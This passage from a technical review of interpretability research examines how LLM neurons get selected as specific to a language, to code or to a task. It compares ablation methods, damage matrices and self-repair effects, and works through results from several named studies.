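Friston and Price describe this pattern in patients with brain damage. Reading aloud seems to use either of two routes, one through the parietal cortex and one through the putamen and insula. Patients with damage to only one route could still read, but a patient with damage to both could not. Studying damage to one region at a time can't reveal such a pair. A filter that always excludes S has the same limitation, because the researcher never suppresses S and T together.

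The analogy with brain imaging has limits. In the object-naming study, the region's activity itself changed, and a rule that compares the sizes of two scores could detect this. In the example with S and T, S is equally active on maths and Wikipedia and only its effect differs, so no rule that uses activity alone can detect the difference.

### Testing the three groups separately

Comparing a filtered selection with an unfiltered one doesn't show what the excluded neurons do, because both contain target-only (specific) neurons. A more direct test would compare three groups: the target-only neurons that the filter keeps, the shared neurons it excludes, and reference-only neurons, which rank high on the reference set but not on the target set.

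The researcher would suppress one group at a time, with the same number of neurons from each group in every layer, and measure performance on the target, the reference and several unrelated tasks. A random group of the same size would serve as a control.

Wang and colleagues don't run this test. The classes in *Sharing Matters* differ in size, and Zhang and colleagues suppress nested sets of neurons. But *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) does suppress the same number of neurons in every condition, including a random one, and compares the loss in English with the loss in other languages.

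The smallest group limits how many channels each group can have. In Qwen3-4B, at least about a third of the top 1 per cent of attention channels for maths or code also rank in the top 1 per cent for Wikipedia articles. That overlap would allow roughly 9 to 14 channels per layer in each group on average, with fewer in layers where the lists overlap less. This is enough for a useful test, since five unfiltered channels per layer have a clear effect on code.

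Suppressing ten shared neurons is a stronger intervention than suppressing ten target-only neurons if the shared neurons make larger contributions to the residual stream. Researchers could reduce this difference by pairing each shared neuron with a target-only neuron in the same layer that has a similar target score.

The results would bear on the dispute about attention as follows.

| Result | Likely meaning |
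|---|---|
| Shared group harms all tasks | These neurons are general machinery, and excluding them protects other tasks |
| Shared group harms mainly the target | The filter discards useful neurons |
| Shared group harms nothing | These neurons are unimportant or have backups |
| Target-only group harms nothing | The score finds little target-specific signal, or backups hide it |
| Reference-only group harms the target | The target ranking misses neurons that the behaviour needs |

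The second row would support Wang and colleagues' explanation. If neither the shared nor the target-only channels mattered more for the target than for other tasks, the rival explanation would be more plausible, at least for the score used.

Adding a run that suppresses the target-only and shared groups together would turn this into a factorial design. Let $D_T$ and $D_S$ be the loss in target performance from suppressing each group alone, and $D_{TS}$ the loss from suppressing both. The interaction is

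$$I = D_{TS} - D_T - D_S .$$

If the groups contribute independently, the joint loss is the sum of the separate losses and $I$ is zero. If the model needs both groups, as in the multiplication example, the separate and joint losses are all 1 and $I = 1-1-1 = -1$. If either group is enough, the separate losses are 0, the joint loss is 1 and $I = 1$.

Because accuracy can't fall below zero, it can make two groups of neurons appear to interact when they don't. Suppressing the filtered MLP neurons for code already lowers MBPP+ accuracy to about 3 per cent, so suppressing the shared neurons as well could hardly lower it further. $I$ would then be negative even if the groups worked independently. Suppressing smaller groups would avoid this problem, as would measuring the probability of correct answers instead of accuracy.

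### Shorter lists, penalties and separate reporting

One remedy is to exclude fewer neurons, which keeps those near the cutoff, such as C in the earlier six-neuron example. It doesn't keep neuron A, which is excluded first because it has the highest score on both sets. Similarly, if the useful attention channels also have the highest scores on Wikipedia text, a shorter exclusion list will still include them.

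Researchers could increase the reference budget from zero in small steps and measure target and collateral damage at each step. They might also use different budgets for attention and MLP modules, since the same budget removes a larger share of the neurons selected in attention modules.

A penalty lowers a shared neuron's rank instead of excluding it. Zhang and colleagues do something similar by weighing how specific a neuron is against how often it is active. They take the entropy of its activity across languages, subtract a multiple of its highest activation probability, and select the neurons with the lowest scores. For example, one neuron might be active on 90 per cent of tokens in each of only three languages, and another on 30 per cent of tokens in only one. With a multiple of 1, their scores are 0.20 and −0.30, so the specific neuron ranks first. With a multiple of 2, the scores are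 −0.70 and −0.60, so the partly shared neuron ranks first.

This keeps active neurons that several languages share, but the result depends on the multiple. Zhang and colleagues choose it automatically to exclude the most widely shared neurons, those active in every language.

A penalty also can't separate useful shared neurons from the others. If the imaginary comma neuron and quantity tracker from the first section have identical scores on both datasets, a penalty weak enough to keep the quantity tracker will also keep the comma neuron.

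Researchers can also leave the shared neurons alone during the intervention but still report them as part of the mechanism. Suppressing T is enough to stop a model from doubling numbers, and leaving S active avoids harming other tasks that use it. But an explanation of how the model doubles numbers has to include both T and S.

Some evidence supports leaving out shared neurons when amplifying activity. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025), neurons selected by entropy overlapped less between languages than those from a baseline method, and amplifying them worked better. The two methods may also differ in other ways, so the lower overlap may not be the cause.

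The explanation could simply start by reporting how many neurons are shared. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) divides the number of important neurons that all languages share by the average number that are exclusive to one language. With 300 shared neurons and an average of 100 exclusive ones, the ratio is 3. This would show that a list of exclusive neurons covers only a small part of what the model uses, but not which shared neurons matter.

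Listing every shared neuron would include too many, because the comma neuron would appear in the explanation of almost everything the model writes. A researcher could list a shared neuron only if suppressing it harms the target behaviour more than other tasks, or changes the effect of suppressing the behaviour-specific neurons. The second condition matters for neurons like the quantity tracker, which may be essential to several tasks and so fail the first.

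## Whether selectively active neurons are the ones a behaviour needs

The neurons a filter keeps can also be misleading, because a behaviour may not depend on the neurons specific to it. When researchers intervened on such neurons, the effect was large in some domains, but in others it was smaller than for randomly selected neurons.

### Languages and code, but not academic subjects

Armstrong and colleagues applied one method to two sets of domains. The first set is English, Spanish, Chinese and code. The second is exam questions in quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They measured 939,008 MLP neurons across Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, and ranked them by domain share, the fraction of a neuron's total activity that falls in one domain.

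Depending on the model, between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of neurons have a share above 60 per cent for one of the languages or for code. No neuron in any of the models has a share that high for an academic subject. At the 99th percentile, a neuron's highest subject share is at most 38.8 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent that equal activity in all four subjects would give.

The models still represent the subject. Armstrong and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, and it identified a question's subject with over 85 per cent accuracy. A probe can add up slight differences across thousands of neurons, even if no single neuron would be a useful guide to the subject.

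A rank filter selects a fixed number of neurons, so it will appear to isolate specific neurons even where none exist. If no neuron is specific to biology, the filter still returns a full list, and only the scores show that the selected neurons are barely more active on biology than on history.

The absence of subject neurons may be partly due to the measure, however. Domain share uses the average absolute activation over all tokens, so low background activity counts towards every domain. Suppose a neuron has a background activation of 0.3 everywhere and rises to 4 at one token in ten, but only in quantitative questions. Its average is 0.67 in quantitative questions and 0.30 in each of the other three subjects, so its quantitative share is 43 per cent. It would miss the threshold even though its activation rises only in that subject. A language affects nearly every token, so background activity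 dilutes the shares of language neurons much less.

### The damage matrix

To test whether the domains depend on these neurons, Armstrong and colleagues suppressed the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest share for each domain and measured the damage in all four domains. The results form a damage matrix with one row for each group of suppressed neurons and one column for each domain tested. If each domain depends on its own group of neurons and not on the other groups, the diagonal entries are large and the rest are near zero.

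Suppressing 2 per cent of a model's neurons can do harm whichever ones they are. Each entry therefore subtracts the effect of a random mask, which suppresses an equal number of randomly chosen neurons:

$$\Delta_{d'\to d} = L_d(\text{neurons for } d') - L_d(\text{random neurons}).$$

For languages and code, $L_d$ is the loss on text from domain $d$, meaning the logarithm of perplexity. If this loss on Chinese text is 2.0 in the intact model, 2.3 with the random mask and 5.3 with the Chinese neurons suppressed, the entry is 5.3 − 2.3 = 3.0. An entry of zero means that suppressing the selected neurons raises the loss only as much as the random mask does.

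| Model | Own domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 0.006 |

An increase of 1.82 multiplies perplexity by about 6, and an increase of 3.37 multiplies it by about 29. Suppressing the Chinese neurons in Mistral has the largest effect, adding 8.58 on Chinese text and 0.013 on English. Suppressing only 0.5 per cent of the model's neurons (2,293) still adds 6.09 on Chinese. The damage is greater in the larger models, but the three models come from different families, so size may not be the cause.

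For academic subjects, Armstrong and colleagues measured accuracy instead and describe the matrix as flat. Their averages are 0.121 to 0.181 for a subject's own neurons and 0.031 to 0.076 for those of other subjects. If these are fractions of 1, as they seem to be, suppressing a subject's neurons lowers accuracy by 12 to 18 percentage points in that subject and 3 to 8 in the others, beyond the effect of a random mask. This shows some selectivity, though it is weak. The elementary-science neurons are the least specific, because suppressing them lowers accuracy in every subject.

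Armstrong and colleagues argue that neurons specialise only where the training data divides cleanly by token. Chinese text and Python programs consist of largely different tokens, whereas biology and physics questions share most of their words. This explanation fits the results, but Armstrong and colleagues didn't test it by training models on differently divided data.

### Code neurons and grade-school maths

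They also tested the language and code selections on 150 problems from GSM8K. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Neurons suppressed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Suppressing the code neurons lowers scores on the maths problems by 16 to 24 points more than the random mask does, although the problems are written in English prose. The damage matrix doesn't show this because it has no column for maths. As with the filtered code neurons in Qwen3-4B, a comparison with prose does not filter out the neurons that code and maths share.

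The sizes of these effects are uncertain because Armstrong and colleagues drew only one random mask. It raised Qwen's accuracy by 5 points, which they attribute to chance. Masking the code neurons lowered accuracy by 12, 32 and 23 points when compared with the intact models instead of the randomly masked ones.

Suppressing Llama's English neurons also lowers its score by 13 points more than the random mask does, and suppressing its Chinese neurons lowers it by 10 points more. The researchers presume, but have not established, that Llama's training data contained more Chinese maths than the other models' data did.

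### Language neurons and exam scores

Le and Li (*CRANE*, 2026) tested whether exam performance in a language depends on the neurons selected by LAPE, Tang and colleagues' entropy rule. They suppressed these neurons for English, Chinese and Vietnamese in the older model LLaMA-2-7B and tested it on a multiple-choice benchmark in each language.

They compared LAPE with their own method, CRANE, which uses AttnLRP to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output. CRANE then selects neurons whose contributions to one language have high kurtosis, a statistic that is large when a few examples have extreme values. As a control, they suppressed equal numbers of random neurons.

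| Neurons suppressed | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.00 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.00 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.33 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.08 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.47 |
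| Random, English budget | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.13 |
| Random, Chinese budget | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.15 |
| Random, Vietnamese budget | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.06 |

LangSpec-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the drop in the target language's score divided by the sum of that drop and the largest drop in another language. Recall is the target drop divided by the target language's original score. For CRANE's Vietnamese neurons, the target drop is 14.9 points and the largest other drop is 10.6, so precision is 0.58, recall is 0.40 and LangSpec-F1 is 0.47.

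Suppressing the LAPE neurons has almost no effect, and for every language it scores lower than the random control. This is good evidence that answering these questions doesn't depend much on neurons that pass a strict selectivity test. However, the model was only 10 to 12 points above guessing in Chinese and Vietnamese, so its scores in those languages couldn't fall far.

The evidence for CRANE itself is weaker. Its neurons clearly matter, but they are not very specific. Suppressing the English neurons removes 53 per cent of the model's margin over guessing in English and 75 per cent in Vietnamese. In the chat version of the model, suppressing the same neurons lowers GPT-4o's ratings of open-ended answers by 2.0 points out of 10 in English and 3.8 in Vietnamese. On the exam benchmarks, CRANE's Chinese neurons score 0.08 and random ones score 0.15, although Le and Li say that CRANE beats the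 random control in every setting.

### Attempts to improve other languages

In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested whether adjusting language neurons improves a model's weak languages, as it might if those neurons carry the model's ability in a language, and found no consistent improvement. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on a task in English and tested each model in languages such as Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. During the test, they replaced the activations of the tested language's neurons with fixed values, such as the neurons' averages on Wikipedia text in that language.

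Fine-tuning the language neurons didn't help either. On XNLI in Vietnamese, Llama scored 80.1 per cent after its Vietnamese neurons were tuned and 80.2 after its English ones were. Tuning random neurons gave similar results. The attention layers were also tuned in every case, which may have left little for tuning the neurons to improve.

The model may need the neurons even if setting them to a fixed value doesn't improve performance, because their activity may already be about right. A fixed value also erases any variation between tokens that the task requires. The study's suppression results are more relevant to whether the model needs the neurons. The table shows these results for LAPE neurons, with accuracy for XNLI and the percentage of exactly correct answers for XQuAD, which tests the model on questions about a passage.

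| Model and language | XNLI, intact | XNLI, suppressed | XQuAD, intact | XQuAD, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.8 | 41 | 32 |
| Llama, Hindi | 75.0 | 74.4 | 38 | 23 |
| Mistral, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.2 | 39 | 13 |
| Mistral, Hindi | 76.1 | 74.9 | 38 | 22 |

Whether language neurons look necessary depends heavily on the test. Setting them to zero lowers the XQuAD score by between a fifth and two thirds, which contradicts Mondal and colleagues' conclusion that it doesn't significantly degrade task performance. Their conclusion does hold for XNLI, where the model only chooses between three labels.

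### Units for reasoning about beliefs

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a method from brain imaging to look for units that support reasoning about other people's minds. They gave models ten stories in which a character has a false belief and ten in which a photograph shows an outdated scene. Both kinds of story involve an outdated representation of the world, but only the first involves a mind, so the photograph stories serve as a closely matched reference set. They also contrasted hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to look for units that support mathematical reasoning.

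They ranked units by a t-value, which is the difference between a unit's average activations on the two sets divided by the standard error of that difference. They then zeroed the top 1 per cent, the bottom 1 per cent or a random 1 per cent of units in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models.

The top units were no more important than the controls on any benchmark. On a set of maths problems, suppressing the bottom units lowered performance significantly more than suppressing the top or random ones. Suppressing units from the arithmetic contrast also lowered performance on all three tests of reasoning about beliefs more than suppressing units from the stories did.

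These results count against this way of selecting units, but less clearly against selectivity in general. Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as those with the lowest activation, but a unit with a strongly negative t-value is reliably *more* active on the reference set. A unit with an activation of −5 on belief stories and 5 on photograph stories would rank at the bottom, even though it separates the two perfectly. Units with t-values near zero would be a better control.

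The contrasts may also be too weak. In Llama-3.1-8B, selecting the top 1 per cent gives about 1,300 units even if none responds reliably. Ten stories of each kind give little data for telling signal from noise. Hard and easy sums both require addition and subtraction, so the contrast may remove the units that do the arithmetic and keep those that respond to three-digit numbers.

The units also differ from the neurons discussed so far, because they are coordinates of the residual stream after each layer. Setting one to zero deletes everything that earlier layers have written to it.

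### Neurons that are quiet on the target

If a neuron's activation always lies between 3 and 4 in French and between 1 and 2 in every other language, LAPE treats it as equally active in all of them, because every value is above zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the whole distribution of activations instead. For a neuron with distributions $p_k$ and $p_{k'}$ in two languages, the overlap is

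$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\left(p_k(v),\,p_{k'}(v)\right)dv ,$$

which is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they never coincide. The method splits the languages into two groups with as little overlap as possible and assigns the neuron to the smaller group.

The study replaces each activation with the neuron's average over the other languages. The table compares this with setting activations to zero in Llama-3.1-8B. The values are increases in loss on Wikipedia text in the neurons' own language.

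| Language | LAPE neurons | Zero | Average | Distribution-aware neurons | Zero | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 188 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| French | 822 | 0.121 | 0.141 | 780 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 0.066 | 0.075 | 616 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Japanese | 871 | 1.724 | 2.169 | 247 | 0.834 | 1.596 |
| Chinese | 715 | 0.280 | 0.332 | 27 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

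When activations are replaced with averages, the new method finds neurons that matter in English, while LAPE finds none. An equally large change to other neurons would probably not do the same damage. As a control, the researchers shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations, and the loss rose by an average of only 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons.

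But the English result doesn't show that processing English depends on the output of these neurons. Their average activation is 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages. Setting them to zero on English text therefore barely changes their activation, and the loss hardly changes. Setting them to 0.69 raises them to a level they normally reach only on other languages. Processing English seems to require that they stay inactive, so one could equally call them neurons for everything but English.

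A generation experiment fits this interpretation. The researchers turned on the English neurons that are normally negative on English while pushing another language's neurons towards their usual values, and the model switched to that language 75 per cent of the time. When they instead turned on the English neurons that are positive on English, it switched only 15 per cent of the time. Reference-set filtering would probably miss the first group, because it selects neurons that score high on the target.

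### What replaces the activation

A neuron's activation can be replaced with zero or with its average over a dataset. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also considers replacing it with its value on another randomly chosen input, which is known as resampling.

Setting a neuron's activation to zero can exaggerate the neuron's importance. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on every input, it carries no information about the text, but later layers may rely on its constant contribution, so zeroing it could still cause errors. Replacing the activation with its average, which is also 5, would leave the model unchanged. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) warns that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later components outside their usual range.

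Setting a neuron's activation to zero can also understate its importance, as results from Mondal and colleagues suggest. Exact answers on Vietnamese XQuAD fell from 41 to 32 per cent when they set the activations of LAPE neurons in Llama to zero, but to 10 per cent when they set them to their 10th percentile. The larger drop isn't necessarily the better estimate of the neurons' importance, because the lower value may introduce a misleading signal as well as remove a useful one.

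Replacing a neuron's activation with its average tests different things depending on which text the average is taken over. For a Spanish neuron, using its average on Spanish text removes what distinguishes one Spanish sentence from another. Using its average on other languages also gives later layers a signal that the text isn't Spanish, which can impair the model's Spanish even if the neuron normally contributes nothing to it.

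The choice of replacement value often makes little difference. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), results with zero, average and resampled values were within seven points of each other when the researchers replaced the components they had identified. But when they kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction stayed the same in 33 per cent of cases with zero and 3 per cent with resampling. Zeroing everything else also removes components that oppose the prediction, which makes the remaining ones look more capable than they are.

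### Self-repair

Suppressing a neuron can also understate its importance because other parts of the model compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of one attention layer and found that another layer partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar compensation for individual attention heads on general text, though it was incomplete and varied between heads.

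In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensating neurons already counteract the main signal in the intact model, so removing the signal merely ends that effect rather than switching on a backup. In each of the four models they studied, one or two neurons account for just over half of the verdict on whether a statement is true or false.

They varied the signal from these main neurons in steps. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 at the normal activation, 0 halfway between the activations for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 at the activation for the opposite version. The contribution of a later neuron $r$ to the correct verdict was close to a straight line:

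$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda .$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the neuron is a counterweight. Suppose the main neuron adds 10 to the model's preference for the correct answer and a counterweight adds $1-3\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the main neuron's signal is removed. The total is $10-2=8$ in the intact model and $0+1=1$ after the removal. The preference therefore falls by 7, although the main neuron was contributing 10.

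Of the 81 later neurons and other directions they tested, 68 had a reliably nonzero slope, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. They chose all 81 because their outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may be different elsewhere. The straight-line fit held only for doses between −1 and 1.

Setting a neuron to zero can produce a dose outside that range. Suppose a main neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false version, so the midpoint is 4. Zero is then a dose of −2 on the true statement, which goes well past a full reversal of the signal and damages the verdict. On the false statement, zero is a dose of 2, which strengthens the signal for "false".

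Counterweights make a filtered selection harder to interpret. A specific neuron may look unimportant because suppressing it also silences the counterweights that oppose it. The selection may also include counterweights, since they can be active only on the target, and suppressing these would improve performance.

### Why the results differ

The results conflict less once we separate the domain, the score and the outcome. Armstrong and colleagues found strongly selective neurons for languages but not for school subjects, but more narrowly defined tasks in English can also have specific neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested for task-specific neurons in five models and six tasks, including addition and science questions. It scored neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, using pairs of inputs with different correct answers.

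For each task, they suppressed the neurons that ranked in the top 10 per cent on at least half of the examples. This reduced performance on that task far more than suppressing another task's neurons did. It also reduced accuracy more than suppressing an equal number of randomly selected neurons, by roughly half of the model's original accuracy, although the effect was small for two of the tasks. Their conclusions also held when they replaced the neurons' activations with averages instead of zero.

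Scoring neurons by their effects can thus find specific ones even when the tasks share a language. But these neurons made up only about 4 per cent of the top-ranked neurons for a typical example, so most of the neurons that matter differ from one addition problem to the next. Two ways of estimating effects also produced quite different lists, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.16. The selected neurons can therefore be causally important and specific to a behaviour without giving a complete or unique account of it.

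The choice of reference domains explains another apparent conflict. The neurons that Armstrong and colleagues identified as Chinese have a very large effect on Chinese text, whereas the distribution-aware method finds almost no neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that are both specific to Chinese and important for it. That method also included Japanese among its reference domains, and it assigned 93 per cent of the neurons it associated with Chinese to a group of languages, most often Chinese and Japanese. Replacing the activations of the 232 neurons for that pair raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Armstrong and colleagues had no Japanese text, so neurons like these would have counted as specific to Chinese.

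The outcome measured probably matters most for the disagreement over language neurons. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues, Spanish and Chinese neurons concentrate in the final layers, where a neuron's output affects the next token fairly directly. Suppressing the Chinese neurons could make Chinese characters very unlikely without preventing the model from understanding a Chinese question. The loss on Chinese text would then rise sharply, while accuracy on an exam that requires only a letter might barely change.

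Other results are consistent with this. LAPE neurons had little effect on multiple-choice exams and XNLI but a large effect on XQuAD. In the distribution-aware study, intervening on a language's LAPE neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy in that language by 2.8 points on multiple-choice reading questions and 7.0 points on maths problems. Intervening on the neurons selected by the study's own method lowered it by 4.9 and 9.4 points. The two benchmarks differ in more than answer format, and the maths one covers fewer languages.

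Researchers could test the explanation directly by suppressing one set of Chinese neurons and asking the model the same Chinese questions, with the answer required as a letter, a sentence in Chinese, or in English. If accuracy fell only when the model had to write Chinese, the model would need those neurons to produce Chinese but not to understand it.
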